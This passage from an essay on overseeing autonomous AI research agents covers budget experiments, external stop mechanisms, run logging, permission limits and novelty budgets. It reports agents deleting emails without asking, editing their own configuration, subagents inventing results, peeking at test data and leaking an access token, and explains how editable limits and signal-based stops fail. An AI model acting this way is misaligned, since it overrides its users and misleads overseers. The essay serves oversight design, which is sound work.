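To check, the researchers repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its developer's own scaffold. An outer program restarted the agent whenever it stopped early with time and money left. This time the agent used the whole $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing. The agent's paper again made no new contribution. Restarting the agent had fixed the early stopping but not the poor pacing. Releasing $500 a day for six days would have spread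 out the spending, though it wouldn't have improved the agent's judgment about what to test.

This check changed the model and the scaffold together, so it can't separate their effects, but it does make a fault specific to OpenClaw less likely to be the whole explanation. A reader of AI as Normal Technology, where the researchers also described the study, objected that budgeting and deciding when to stop exploring look like properties of the scaffold. The researchers agreed that evaluations should treat the model and scaffold as a pair, which is what matters to an operator setting limits anyway.

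The evidence has other weaknesses. It comes from five runs on two questions, and two of the runs were pilots with the model's reasoning switched off. People chose both questions, so the study covers only within-goal exploration. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. The researchers acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology that they are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, which could have influenced the design. They published the expert reviews but withheld the detailed logs for the question whose original paper was not yet public. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

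### A stop and a record the system can't change

An agent can lose an instruction from its memory. In the case of the deleted emails, the agent lost the order to ask before acting. A limit in a settings file is no safer if the agent can edit the file. Sheth and colleagues point to "Self-Evolve" add-ons for OpenClaw, which let agents change their own configuration, prompts and memory without asking the user.

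The stop therefore has to run somewhere the agent can't access, such as a separate account with the compute provider. One way to build it is to have a controlling program grant only enough compute for one 10-unit stage, then renew the grant only if the line is within its limits. If the controller crashes, or somebody cuts it off from the agent, the work ends within 10 units. With a stop that depends on sending the agent a signal, the work continues when the signal doesn't arrive.

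Stopping a run also has to stop everything the agent has started. The agents in the six-day experiment rented machines and delegated work to subagents, and ending only the main program could leave those running. Operators can test for this by stopping a harmless run without warning and checking what is still active an hour later.

A finished paper can omit many problems that are visible in the logs. *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports signs that some AI research systems chose inappropriate benchmarks and looked at test data, which should stay hidden until the final check. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which subagents invented or misrepresented results. The main agent caught all five, so none appears in the final papers, and a reviewer could find them only in the logs.

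Both agents in that study supplied code to reproduce every result they reported. The code is useful, but it can't reveal experiments that an agent ran and left out. To reveal those, the record has to list every run as it starts, before anyone knows its result.

The review procedure also needs to be written down in advance. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes five runs in which an AI system framed its own questions. The researchers fixed the prompt, output format and scripts for their AI reviewers before sending out any paper. After one reviewer had already read the source files, they switched to reviewing the published PDFs and reported the change. Because they had written the plan down first, readers can see where they departed from it.

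Reading a full record takes a long time. Kirgis and colleagues spent over a hundred hours on their agents' logs. Even spread over all five runs, that is at least 20 hours per run, ten times the two hours per report assumed earlier for a checkpoint. An operator with many lines could check a random sample instead. If a reviewer reads the full record of one line in ten, and the system has mislabelled 20 lines, the reviewer has an 88% chance of checking at least one of them. If it has mislabelled only five, the chance is 41%. Small systems are harder to check by sampling, though they also have fewer records to read.

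### Why a compute cap doesn't limit harm

Even if these limits work perfectly, they may not protect the operator, because the harm an action does has no fixed relation to the compute it uses. For example, deleting a database takes less compute than summarising it.

Suppose each action outside the system's own machines, such as changing a file on someone else's server, uses 0.01 units and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing serious harm. A system that used its whole 150-unit exploration budget on such actions could take 15,000 of them, and the chance of at least one serious harm would be about 78%. Halving the budget to 75 units lowers that chance only to 53%. A limit of ten outside actions lowers it to 0.1%, however much compute the system has.

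The harm may also fall on somebody else. If agents in a security test broke into another company's servers, a meter on the agents' own compute wouldn't measure the damage to that company.

### Limits on permissions

A permission limit controls what the system can do, regardless of its goal. The operator can let it read data but not change it, confine its programs to a sandbox (an environment cut off from other systems), or require a person's approval for any irreversible action.

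Sheth and colleagues recommend restricting real-world actions while oversight methods mature. Albert, the system on ARIA's benchmark, already works under a strict version of this restriction, with three to six simulated instruments in each virtual world. ARIA's stated reason for using simulation is the difficulty of connecting real laboratory equipment, but simulation also means that a bad experiment can't break anything. However, the results show only how well Albert searches under hidden rules, not whether it can make a discovery in a real laboratory.

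The agents in the six-day experiment had much broader access, including the open web and an email account. They used it to search the literature and send drafts to outside reviewers. One agent also put an access token, which works like a password, into its code repository. Kirgis and colleagues list this as a safety-relevant mistake. An operator can limit the harm from such mistakes by issuing tokens that work for only one service and expire after a day.

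Cutting off web access entirely would be safer, but it would make exploration much less worthwhile, because an agent that follows an odd result needs to find out whether anyone else has seen it. A saved copy of the scientific literature would cover most of that need, but someone would still have to handle the agent's requests for new datasets and outside reviews.

Permissions should depend on what an action can do, not on whether the work is exploratory. If goal work came with wider permissions, a system would have another reason to label its side projects as goal work. If both have the same permissions, a labelling mistake wastes compute but doesn't allow new kinds of harm.

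### Budgets for novelty and complexity

Permissions limit a system's actions, but harmless-looking experiments inside a sandbox can also produce a dangerous result. Sheth and colleagues suggest complexity and novelty budgets to keep results within what overseers can understand.

Complexity is the easier of the two to measure, at least roughly. An operator could count the lines of code changed or the interacting parts, or record how long a reviewer needs to understand the result. Each measure has obvious gaps. For example, a one-line change can alter what an entire program does, and a long change may only rename variables.

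The definition of open-endedness already measures novelty by the observer's prediction error. If the observer's model assigned probability $P$ to a result, one standard measure of the surprise is $-\log_2 P$ bits. A result with one chance in two has a surprise of 1 bit, and a result with one chance in 1,000 has about 10 bits.

Let $M_t$ be what the observer knew at the last review and $\mathcal{L}(M_t, A)$ the error in predicting a new result $A$ from that knowledge. The operator could let work continue as long as

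$$\mathcal{L}(M_t, A) \le \kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the novelty budget. When a result exceeds it, work stops until the reviewer has studied what the system found, and the comparison then starts again from the reviewer's new state of knowledge. This amounts to a checkpoint that comes when the work becomes surprising instead of after a set amount of compute.

Measuring from the last review also prevents a system from drifting a long way in small steps. If the operator compared each result only with the one before, 20 modest changes could make the research unrecognisable to reviewers, even though each stayed within the limit.

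Random noise is hard to predict, so under this measure a page of meaningless digits would use up the budget. One remedy is to count only the surprise that disappears once the observer has studied similar results. This excludes noise, which stays just as unpredictable, but it takes extra results and time. A more serious problem is that the observer would have to be a model, because a human reviewer can't give a probability for every possible result. A language model trained on far more text than the reviewer has read may predict a result well even when the reviewer doesn't understand it at all, and the stop would then come too late.

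A strict cap would also exclude some of the most valuable work. Suppose it blocks 20% of worthless lines and half of the stepping stones, because stepping stones tend to look stranger. Only about one in 31 of the remaining lines is then a stepping stone, down from one in 20, and the value a stepping stone needs for exploration to be worthwhile rises from 600 units to about 940. Sending surprising lines to a reviewer instead of blocking them would lose fewer stepping stones, provided the reviewer isn't also biased against strange-looking lines.

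Novelty is also a poor guide to danger, because many strange results are harmless and many harmful actions are routine. Deleting messages is one of the most predictable things an email agent can do, so a limit on surprise would probably not have protected the mailbox.
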